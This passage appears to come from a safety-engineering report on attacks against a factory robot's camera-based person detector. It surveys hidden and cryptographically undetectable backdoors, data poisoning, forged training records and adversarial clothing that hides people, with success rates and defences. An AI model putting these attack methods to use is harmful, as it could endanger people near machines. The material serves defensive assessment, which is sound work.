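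*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and considers a car with a front-facing camera. An attacker could print the trigger and stick it on a surface. In one version, the backdoor activates only if the trigger is on a particular object, such as the rear of a red car. A tester who held a copy of the trigger against a wall would see the model work normally.

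*DETOUR* (2026) compares attacks on object detectors on criteria that include whether the trigger works at any location and from several viewing angles. A printed trigger in a factory would have to do both, because people and robots move around there.

### Backdoors that acceptance tests can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a manufacturer can fail to find a backdoor even by testing harder. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns a model that works well but contains a backdoor, and secretly keeps the key. With the key, the company can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

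#### Hiding the trigger from tests

Their more general construction uses a digital signature, the same tool the robot uses to check its updates. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. The check treats some of the numbers in each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's normal answer. Only someone with the private key can produce an input that passes.

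The proof, like nearly all cryptography, relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. If the assumption holds, a tester without the key cannot find, in a practical amount of time, even one input on which the original and altered models give different answers. The result applies to any classifier.

If the detector finds every one of 10,000 people in an acceptance test, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people under similar conditions. That conclusion is still correct for a model with such a backdoor, because people who walk past by chance don't carry valid signatures. But even a test with a million such people would give no information about whether the detector misses someone who has the key.

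A camera makes the attack harder because the signature has to reach the model with the right numerical values, and a printed pattern seen through a lens at changing distances won't reproduce them exactly. An attacker who could insert images on the cable would avoid this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance, so camera noise is not a reliable defence.

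#### Hiding it from someone who reads the weights

A customer who examines the model's structure might notice the added signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also considered a customer who has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from this customer is strictly harder, because anyone with the weights can also run every test that needs only the model's answers.

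"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a dishonest company can hide a backdoor in some simple networks with one hidden layer. The training program draws the first layer of weights at random and never adjusts them. The company instead draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which designers of new encryption methods also assume to be hard. The company can run the agreed training program on exactly the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

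The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who sees this backdoor used once can copy it, because the same secret pattern activates it on any input. The proof also doesn't apply to the robot's detector, which has many layers, all adjusted by training.

#### Extending the proof to practical networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to close that gap. Their attacker takes a clean, trained image classifier, adds a faint pattern to some of its weights and covers the pattern with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, images with the trigger received the attacker's chosen label 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Across their tests, accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

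Finding the pattern is provably as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe to be intractable, so every practical analysis of the weights should fail. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has similar noise added, not with the original weights. If the manufacturer has the hash of the original file from an honest publisher, the altered file will fail an ordinary hash check. Comparing the model's accuracy with the published figure might also reveal a drop of several points.

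Other researchers are trying to strengthen these results. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that would stay hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. An earlier method, summarised in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), converts a network into a logical circuit, hides a backdoor in the circuit with advanced cryptography, and converts the circuit back into a network. Choudhary and colleagues consider that cryptography impractical for now.

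#### A limit on attackers who control only the data

An annotator has less power than a company that runs the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret can reach the model only through the labels of the training examples. The attack works only if the training program learns the secret rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to plant. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory.

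The defender may still be unable to detect the backdoor, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger, and a manufacturer usually gets those only after something has gone wrong. One accident might supply a few images, while the attacker may have used hundreds. The result is still a reason to keep the images from near misses. It also suggests that a manufacturer should look more closely at who controlled the training run than at who supplied individual labels, because someone who controls the run can plant backdoors that are much harder to uncover.

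### Proving how the training went

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss making an untrusted company prove that it trained a model honestly, since it could otherwise hide a backdoor during training. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computer ran a given program on given data, although producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply them, the company could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Even then, the proof helps only customers who know exactly how to train the model and need someone else's computers, because customers who are paying for expertise can't specify the program.

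It takes less computation to keep a detailed record of the run and check only parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this for settling who owns a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the examples used between one save and the next. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training for each and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If a run has 1,000 intervals, repeating ten takes about 1% of the original computation. The comparison must allow for small rounding differences.

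That allowance and the partial checking both leave room for forgery. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who has the finished weights and can modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forged records that pass verification even though they contain steps no honest training could produce. According to *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024), the forger in some attacks first invents the sequence of saved weights and then constructs data that seem to explain it.

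A forgery has worse consequences for poisoning than for ownership, where it means that two people can claim the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery leaves one model with two acceptable histories, one that includes certain training examples and one that doesn't. A supplier could use the second history as false evidence that it had never trained on the clipboard images.

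*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to prove which data produced a model. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't search for a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also tests the saved weights, because neural networks fit the examples they have just seen unusually well for a short time. If the training record lists an image just before a save, the saved weights should fit that image better than similar images the network hadn't seen. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

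A manufacturer could ask a supplier for such a record, which would be good evidence that the supplier did not secretly train on other data. To address the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, the manufacturer should also choose the seed itself, because a supplier could select a seed before committing to it. The record would not expose poisoning if the clipboard images were already in the approved dataset, since the supplier could truthfully prove that it trained on them.

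### Retraining the model or disturbing the trigger

A manufacturer that can't rule out a backdoor might try to remove it without finding it, most simply by retraining the network on trusted images. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that standard training methods leave unchanged. A manufacturer would probably notice if retraining had no effect, but a partial effect is harder to judge. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifiers, the trigger's success rate fell much more in some configurations than in others. Retraining is therefore worth doing, but it gives no figure that a manufacturer could put in a safety argument.

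Another approach adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers over many noisy copies. If the trigger is a very small change to the input, the noise hides it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for triggers much smaller than the noise, whatever the attacker has done to the model. But a yellow clipboard is a large change, and noise strong enough to hide it would also make people hard to see. An attacker who knows how much noise the robot adds can also choose a larger trigger.

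*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. The methods use only the model's answers, not its weights. They depend on the correct answers having a mathematical structure that lets the defender work out the answer for one input from the model's answers to others. It is hard to see what that structure would be when the task is to decide whether a photograph contains a person.

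### Searching a finished model

The undetectability proofs concern the best possible attackers. Many real backdoors are probably cruder, and a scan might find them. The largest test of such scans was TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches.

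Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean ones for comparison. On large models, a backdoor's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

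Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger inversion method, searches for the smallest change that pushes images into a given class. It repeats this for every class and reports a likely backdoor if one class needs a far smaller change than the others. It finds small stickers but can miss triggers spread across the whole image. FeatureRE searches the network's internal calculations instead of the image, and UNICORN searches both.

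Choudhary and colleagues tested all three detection methods against their attack, on three kinds of network and three sets of images. The methods' average score for telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means random guessing. The models were image classifiers. Reese and colleagues found that detection methods often fail when researchers apply them to another type of AI, so a manufacturer would need separate results for person detectors.

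Published scores can also mislead because most test collections stay the same for years. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that a defence tuned to one of these collections can look robust and then fail against attacks missing from it, such as those added during model compilation. The robot's manufacturer compiles its detector for the hardware, so the manufacturer should also scan the compiled version.

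The TrojAI teams also found what they call natural trojans. A model sometimes learns a false shortcut from data no one has tampered with, such as a link between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit it like a planted trigger. The clipboard fault could be one of these if, for example, everyone with a clipboard in the training images was standing behind a desk. The records would then show no tampering, because none took place. The person in the aisle is in the same danger either way, so a manufacturer that finds such a pattern should fix it without waiting to establish who was to blame.

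Completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. They recommend combining careful data sourcing and checks of model provenance with filtering and monitoring during use. A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and it shouldn't replace records of the model's data and training.

### Turning a count of suspect images into a guarantee

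There is one setting in which provenance records support a claim about poisoning with mathematical precision. It requires a different way of training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method:

1. Calculate a simple hash of each training image and use it to assign the image to one of several groups. The assignment depends only on that image.
2. Train a separate model, here called a submodel, on each group.
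3. Give every new image to all the submodels, and take the answer with the most votes.

An attacker who adds one poisoned image changes one group, and so at most one vote.

Suppose the robot has 250 submodels that each vote on whether the zone ahead is empty or contains a person. For one camera image, 175 vote "empty" and 75 vote "person". Every vote that changes sides narrows the gap of 100 by two, so after 50 changes the vote is tied at 125 each. The method breaks ties in favour of whichever answer comes first in a fixed list, so the "empty" result tolerates 50 poisoned images if "empty" is listed first and 49 if "person" is.

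If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result tolerates (*a* − *b* − *t*) ÷ 2 poisoned images, rounded down, where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. For a safety function, the manufacturer should break ties in favor of "person", so that a tie stops the robot.

This number is a robustness certificate, which guarantees that the submodels would have given the same answer without the poisoned images. The answer can still be wrong, since clean submodels also make mistakes. An altered image counts twice, because the attacker has in effect removed the original from one group and added the altered version to another. The 49 in the example would therefore cover only 24 altered images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors whose trigger wouldn't work without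 poisoned training data.

#### The premise that the records supply

The certificate only helps if the attacker can't have added more than 49 images, and the method can't establish that. Provenance records can.

If the records identify the suspect images, the manufacturer should delete them and doesn't need the method. The method is useful when the records limit how many bad images there can be without showing which ones they are. Suppose 1,000 outside contributors send in labelled photographs, and the upload system accepts no more than 20 from each. The manufacturer assumes that at most two contributors work for an attacker. It doesn't know which two, but together they can have added at most 40 images.

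The manufacturer can then build this limit into the robot, so that it treats a zone as empty only if at least 166 of the 250 submodels vote "empty". Even if poisoning had switched 40 of those votes from "person", the vote without poisoning would still have been 126 to 124 for "empty". With 165 votes, it could have been a tie, which goes to "person" because that label is first in the list, so the robot stops.

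The resistance claim is now that two malicious contributors can't make the robot treat a zone as empty if it would otherwise have seen a person there. The records have to show that the upload system enforced the limit, that one person couldn't open ten accounts, and that nobody added images by another route. The dataset's hash shows that the training program used the images that went through this process. Training must also be exactly repeatable, because the proof assumes that the same group of images always produces the same submodel. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the images and fixing the random seeds.

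#### What the guarantee costs

Each submodel sees only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on everything. Levine and Feizi report these results, in which the last column gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer:

| Test images | Submodels | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned images tolerated |
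|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

On photographs, 250 submodels did worse than 50 on both measures. A vote of 175 to 75 may therefore be optimistic for a factory camera, although choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among CIFAR-10's ten. The computing load is also high, since at ten images per second the robot would have to run 2,500 network calculations every second. The method produces a single answer for each image, so a detector that draws boxes would need an adapted version.

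*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image in several submodels in a controlled way. Better voting schemes may add little more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient way of learning. Improvements would then have to come mainly from submodels that learn well from fewer examples.

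### Why a shared backbone breaks the guarantee

Published weights seem to offer this. A developer can take a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained to extract useful features from images, and train only a small final part on each group. The gain in accuracy can be large. In a variant of Levine and Feizi's method, all the submodels share features learned from the whole set of images without labels. With 250 submodels on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.65% to 90.33%.

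They could do this because the variant defends only against an attacker who changes labels. It assumes the images are trustworthy, and the shared features depend only on the images. If an attacker can also tamper with the images or the backbone, one change can affect every submodel. A backdoor in the backbone could make all 250 vote "empty" when a clipboard is in view. The formula would then report the largest possible margin, but the certificate would be worthless, and the robot would keep driving. A limit of 40 images from untrusted contributors wouldn't prevent this, because the poison didn't come from them.

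The manufacturer could train the backbone on images that it fully trusts, or do without one and accept lower accuracy. It could also use five backbones from different suppliers, with 50 submodels on each, so that one bad backbone could change only 50 votes. To withstand both a bad backbone and 40 poisoned images, the robot would need at least 216 votes for "empty" before driving on, and it would probably stop unnecessarily more often.

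This arrangement also needs evidence that the backbones are independent. Two suppliers may have started from the same published weights, and one backdoor in those weights could then change 100 votes. If each supplier's build provenance includes the hash of its starting weights, the manufacturer can compare the hashes to check for a common origin.

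## Evasion: why an unaltered model can still be deceived

A person detector can be deceived even if it contains no backdoor and the manufacturer has settled every question about its data and suppliers. For example, someone can carry out an evasion attack by wearing a printed shirt that makes the detector miss them.

### A wrong answer from the right model

Let *f* be the detector, *x* an image of an aisle with a person in it, and δ the attacker's change to the pixel values. The changed image *x* + δ is an adversarial example if *f*(*x*) is "person", *f*(*x* + δ) is "empty", the person is still in the aisle, and δ is no larger than a stated limit.

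There are several ways to measure the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it also grows as the attacker changes more pixels.

An attacker on a factory floor can choose a pattern to print on clothing but can't edit pixel values directly. How the pattern appears in the image depends on the distance, the light and the wearer's posture. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren et al., 2026), a study of clothing that hides pedestrians from cameras, therefore searches for a single pattern that works across many such conditions.

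A small change to an image can be enough to deceive a detector. Suppose the detector uses the weights from the earlier example, 12, 7, 30 and 5. It multiplies four pixel values, each between 0 and 1, by these weights, adds the results and reports a person if the total is at least 25. An image in which every pixel is 0.5 gives 27, so the detector reports a person. If an attacker darkens every pixel by 0.05, the total falls by 0.05 × 54 = 2.7, to 24.3, and the detector reports an empty aisle. The checksum is still 54 because the weights haven't changed.

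The effect of small deliberate changes grows with the number of pixels. For example, if a detector adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of +1 or −1, changing each pixel by 0.05 in the most harmful direction moves the total by 500. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 5. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why a detector that copes well with camera noise can still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

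None of the robot's integrity evidence changes during such an attack. The hash and signature depend on the files in the manifest, not on the camera image, and the tracing log has no new entry. Every record correctly shows that the robot is running the approved model, even though that model gives the wrong answer.

The input validation in prEN 50742 doesn't help either, because a pixel value of 0.45 is as valid as 0.5, and the check has to accept people in patterned shirts.

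### Patterns that hide people

Huang and colleagues designed their pattern with full access to the detector, a small version of the widely used YOLOv5. They put the pattern on clothing and recorded ten videos, five indoors with a camera 3 metres above the ground and five outdoors with a camera at 5 metres. The detector found the person in every image when the person wore ordinary clothing. The table below gives the results with the pattern. The last column is a calculation for our robot, which stops only after three detections in twelve images. The calculation treats each image as independent.

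| Posture | Images in which the detector found the person | Chance of at least three detections in twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 35.6% | 86% |
| Swinging the arms | 29.3% | 73% |
| Turning around | 17.6% | 36% |
| Running | 15.8% | 29% |
| Standing | 8.7% | 8% |
| Sneaking | 7.5% | 6% |

Under the three-in-twelve rule, the robot would still detect most people who walk normally, but few who stand still. These figures are probably optimistic, because missed detections tend to occur in consecutive images and Huang and colleagues designed their pattern to lengthen these runs. In a simulated street with an older detector, YOLOv2, the median longest run was about 11 missed images, nearly the robot's whole window of twelve.

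Their attack depended heavily on knowing the detector. A pattern designed for YOLOv5 also hid people from YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patterns designed for YOLO models worked only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different structure. Against two of the detectors, the pattern almost stopped working from some angles behind the wearer. Their cameras filmed from above, so the figures may not hold for a camera near the floor.

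An attacker who designs the pattern for Faster R-CNN can fool it much more often. *UV-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 84% in a hallway, 83% on a lawn and 80% in a library for such a pattern, from about a minute of phone video in each place.

The effect of distance varies between studies. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a printed patch weakened as the camera moved away. The detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, rose from 60% at the closest position to 85% at 9 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, found its patches most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that detectors performed worse against the clothing as the wearer's distance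 increased from 5 to 30 metres. This is possibly because a small patch soon becomes too small to see, whereas a pattern across a whole garment remains visible, and because distant people are harder to detect anyway. Short distances matter most for the robot because that is where it has to stop.

Poor light generally helps someone who wants to hide. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* found that the patch became less effective as the light got brighter, and Huang and colleagues found that poor light reduced the detectors' range even without the pattern. But poor light may hinder attacks that create false obstacles. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) studies posters on the road that make a car's detector report objects that aren't there. The researchers didn't test the posters at night or in rain but expected them to work poorly then, because the camera has to see the colours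 accurately. A false obstacle would usually just make our robot stop unnecessarily.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the test closest to our robot's situation. The researchers filmed from a moving car as it approached a person holding either blank paper or a printed patch. With the blank paper, the detector, a small model called YOLOv4-tiny, found the person with over 90% confidence. With the patch, it missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from a distance of 4 metres until the car reached them. Our robot covers 3 metres in two seconds. However, the detector was analysing the video, not controlling the brakes, so the test shows a failure of the model rather than of a complete safety function.

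### From a missed detection to a machine that doesn't stop

Other parts of a machine can compensate for the model's mistakes. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of driver assistance and emergency-vehicle lights, cites an objection to much of the earlier research, that errors in an AI component don't necessarily cause collisions.

In simulations, deceiving the detector sometimes makes a car fail to stop. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car with automatic braking, travelling at 85 km/h, stopped for an ordinary stop sign but drove past an attacked one. *AdROD* (2026) also simulated a car approaching a stop sign, and showed that a defence can work and still be too slow. One of its two defended detectors flags an attack only after losing the sign for several images, and at higher speeds this delay leaves less distance for braking. Our robot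 would travel another 75 centimetres if it waited for five images.

#### The case that attacks rarely work in the field

The best evidence on real products comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested whether stickers on stop signs and speed-limit signs would make four recent cars from popular brands miss the signs. They knew nothing about the cars' software, so they used three published methods to design the stickers on two publicly available models, hoping the stickers would also fool the cars.

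The tests took place in bright afternoon sun on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour, with three runs for each of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model. The attack failed every time in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference, because the copies worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

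The researchers think memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. When the researchers recalculated published results on this basis, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though those attackers had full knowledge of the model.

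Weak test methods are another reason for doubt. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes many papers for presenting isolated successes, which give little indication of how often a patch fails. *AdvScene* (2026) also describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited, despite years of progress in designing them.

#### Why a manufacturer can't rely on this

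Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. One used a method that had originally worked on unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time. An attacker needs only one method that works, and someone who sees the same robot every day can try many. The 28 failures are also limited evidence of resistance, because three failures in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%.

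Memory can't be the whole explanation either. The car that the stickers fooled remembered signs, and the car that didn't remember them resisted all six attacks on it. Memory is also less useful for detecting people than for detecting signs, because people move. The robot may have no earlier sighting of someone who steps out from behind a shelf two metres ahead.

In the traffic-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, the attacker didn't know the model. If the robot's manufacturer started from published weights, an attacker can download the same weights and use them to design a pattern. A stolen copy of the finished detector would help even more. These tests are good evidence that attacks often fail on unfamiliar products, but a manufacturer would need its own tests to claim that its robot resists someone who knows the model.

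### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A manufacturer could add a filter that checks images for adversarial patterns before they reach the detector. "Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses" found in August 2025 that a filter called NAPGuard worked against a printed patch. Less than a year later, Huang and colleagues tried NAPGuard on 525 real images for each of several patterns. It flagged 378 images of an older pattern but only one image of their own, which they had designed to avoid the sharp edges that such filters detect. In the 2025 tests, another filter, PAD, sometimes mistook people for patches, which could make a robot more dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

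Useful tests therefore have to be adaptive, meaning the tester knows how the defence works and designs attacks to get around it. For our robot, the tester should know about the filter, the confirmation rule and any comparison with other sensors.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, shows how much adaptive testing can change a result. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a better attack. The main ranking uses small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. These are some of its results as of April 2026:

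| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best model (adversarial training) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same kind of model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A neural ODE defence from 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse adds a processing step to a trained model. It seemed to improve the best model by about 1.6 percentage points, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the score below that of the original model.

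#### What adversarial training gains and costs

The leading models all use adversarial training, which searches for a small change to each training image that would make the network fail, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. This raised accuracy under attack from zero to almost 74%, but the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images. Results are worse on harder tasks. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best accuracy under attack listed on RobustBench is 42.66%.

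Robust models also tend to be less accurate when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. The best robust model classified 78.80% of normal images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 steps. That model also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower the second figure. A robot maker has to decide how many extra misses it can accept in normal operation in return for fewer under attack.

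The newest models Bunzel found on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the scores may understate what is now possible. A bigger problem for the manufacturer is that the scores don't measure robustness to a printed shirt. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may not resist large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points, across ten models, between robustness as usually measured and robustness to the worst of several types of change. The manufacturer should therefore also train and test its detector with printed patterns.

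Photographs from the factory aren't enough to test adversarial patches, because lighting and posture vary from one attempt to the next. "Robust Physical Adversarial Patches" suggests a controlled method that uses life-size cardboard people in a laboratory and a digital screen that displays one patch after another. A blank screen and a patch of random noise serve as controls, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the body. After these tests, a manufacturer should still drive the complete robot towards a dummy and measure where it stops.

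### Proving that no small change works

Attack tests can only show that the attacks tried didn't work. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the output. In the simple detector with four weights, if an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.03, the total can move by at most 0.03 × 54 = 1.62. The total therefore stays between 25.38 and 28.62, above the threshold of 25, and the detector is certain to report the person. With changes of up to 0.05, the total can fall to 24.3, below the threshold, so the proof fails.

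For a real network, the verification program has to carry such ranges through many layers. The ranges usually become too wide, and the program may fail to prove a true result. Developers can train networks that are easier to verify, but these tend to be less accurate. The RobustBench ranking includes one such network, from 2020, which has a proven accuracy of 32.24% against any change of up to 8 steps but classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Methods have improved since then, but a detector that misses half the people in the aisle would be useless even with a strong proof.

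### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the noise-averaging method mentioned earlier as a defence against small backdoor triggers, gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness for networks that are too large to verify directly. Here, the robot takes the network's most common answer across noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change to the input, measured by the L2 norm, this vote can withstand.

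#### Deriving the radius

Suppose there are only two answers, "person" and "empty". The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gives "person". The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. An attacker moves the image a distance *r* in some direction. Bell-curve noise is the same in every direction, so the proof only has to consider how far the noise moves each copy along that line.
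2. In the worst case, the copies that give "empty" are all at the far end of the line, where the attacker is heading. The detector then answers "person" up to some cut-off distance *t* and "empty" beyond it. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proves that no other arrangement is worse.
3. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ the reverse calculation. Since a share *p* of the copies lies below the cut-off, Φ(*t*/σ) = *p*, and so *t* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).
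4. After the attack, the cut-off is only *t* − *r* away, and the share of "person" answers is Φ((*t* − *r*)/σ). This is more than half as long as *r* is less than *t*.

The guaranteed radius is therefore *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the detector classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "person", then *R* = 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. No change with an L2 norm below 0.58 can change the smoothed detector's output to "empty".

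#### Comparing the radius with a printed patch

A printed patch covering 50 by 50 pixels would affect 7,500 values, because each pixel has three colour values. If the patch changed each value by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change would be 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. This is roughly 74 times the guaranteed radius of 0.58. That radius covers a change of 0.5 to only one of the 7,500 values.

Adding more noise wouldn't solve this. To cover the patch with the same 99% vote, σ would have to be about 18.6 on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and that much noise would hide the person completely.

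The robot can't test every possible noisy copy, so it must estimate *p* from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, it would need 688 copies that all give "person". At ten images per second, that is 6,880 network calculations every second. The method also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported that 49% of ImageNet test images had a correct and guaranteed answer at a radius of 0.5.

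The robot can also certify a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on smoothed classifiers in which the attacked image gets its own certified radius, within which the classifier keeps predicting the wrong class. If a shirt has moved the image far beyond the original image's radius, the robot might report "empty" and certify that small changes wouldn't alter that answer. A certificate calculated during operation therefore doesn't prove that the aisle is empty.

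According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended smoothing to changes of other shapes. For patches, the vote-counting argument from the defence against poisoning is more promising. If the robot divides each image into 40 strips and classifies them separately, a patch that touches three strips can change at most three votes. But this works only if the person is recognisable in enough of the unaffected strips, and a pattern that covers all of someone's clothing may leave no such strips.

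### Why an hourly failure rate doesn't cover attacks

Suppose the earlier figure of one person missed in 10,000 came from tests on ordinary images. If 12 people enter the stopping zone each hour, the expected number of misses is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0012 per hour, about one every 833 hours.

That figure is an average over the people who happened to appear in the tests, whereas an attacker deliberately finds and presents difficult images. If a share *q* of the people entering the zone are attackers, and their pattern works with probability *a*, the rate becomes 12 × [(1 − *q*) ÷ 10,000 + *q* × *a*]. With one attacker in 1,000 and a pattern that works 90% of the time, the rate is about 0.012 per hour, ten times the original figure.

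Ordinary tests provide no estimate of *a*, however many are run, because they don't include the pattern. And *q* isn't a stable property of the factory, since an attacker can decide to come back every ten minutes. This is another reason for the rule in prEN 50742 that the likelihood of being a target is irrelevant. Under that rule, an assessor should ask how often the robot misses a person who is attacking it.

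A manufacturer that compares models only by their error rates on ordinary images may choose the one that is more vulnerable to attack. In the RobustBench figures, the ordinary model gets 5.2% of ordinary images wrong, and the best robust model gets 6.3% wrong. When an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps, the ordinary model gets every image wrong, and the robust model gets 26% wrong.

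Adding a second camera doesn't necessarily help. If both detectors run related models, one pattern may fool them together, as the 87% success rate between YOLOv5 and YOLOv2 suggests. Two detectors that each miss one person in 10,000 would both miss the same person only once in 100 million if their errors were independent, but that multiplication is invalid when one pattern can fool both.

An attacker who can choose the situation doesn't need a special pattern. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used a computer to search for difficult traffic situations and recreated two of them with a real self-driving car on a closed road. In one, a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstacle, and the car failed to react in time in 11 of 15 trials, although the researchers had limited its speed. Nobody had altered the camera's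 view, and the failure was of the complete vehicle. Someone who knows the robot's route could likewise step out from behind a shelf where the robot would have the least time to react.

A manufacturer can still use numbers in a resistance claim if they come from attack tests. For example, if the complete robot stops in all 300 trials with patterns designed by someone who has the model's weights, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that such patterns succeed less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions. The claim has to state the size of the patterns, the distances, the lighting and what the testers knew. It doesn't cover more effective patterns developed later.

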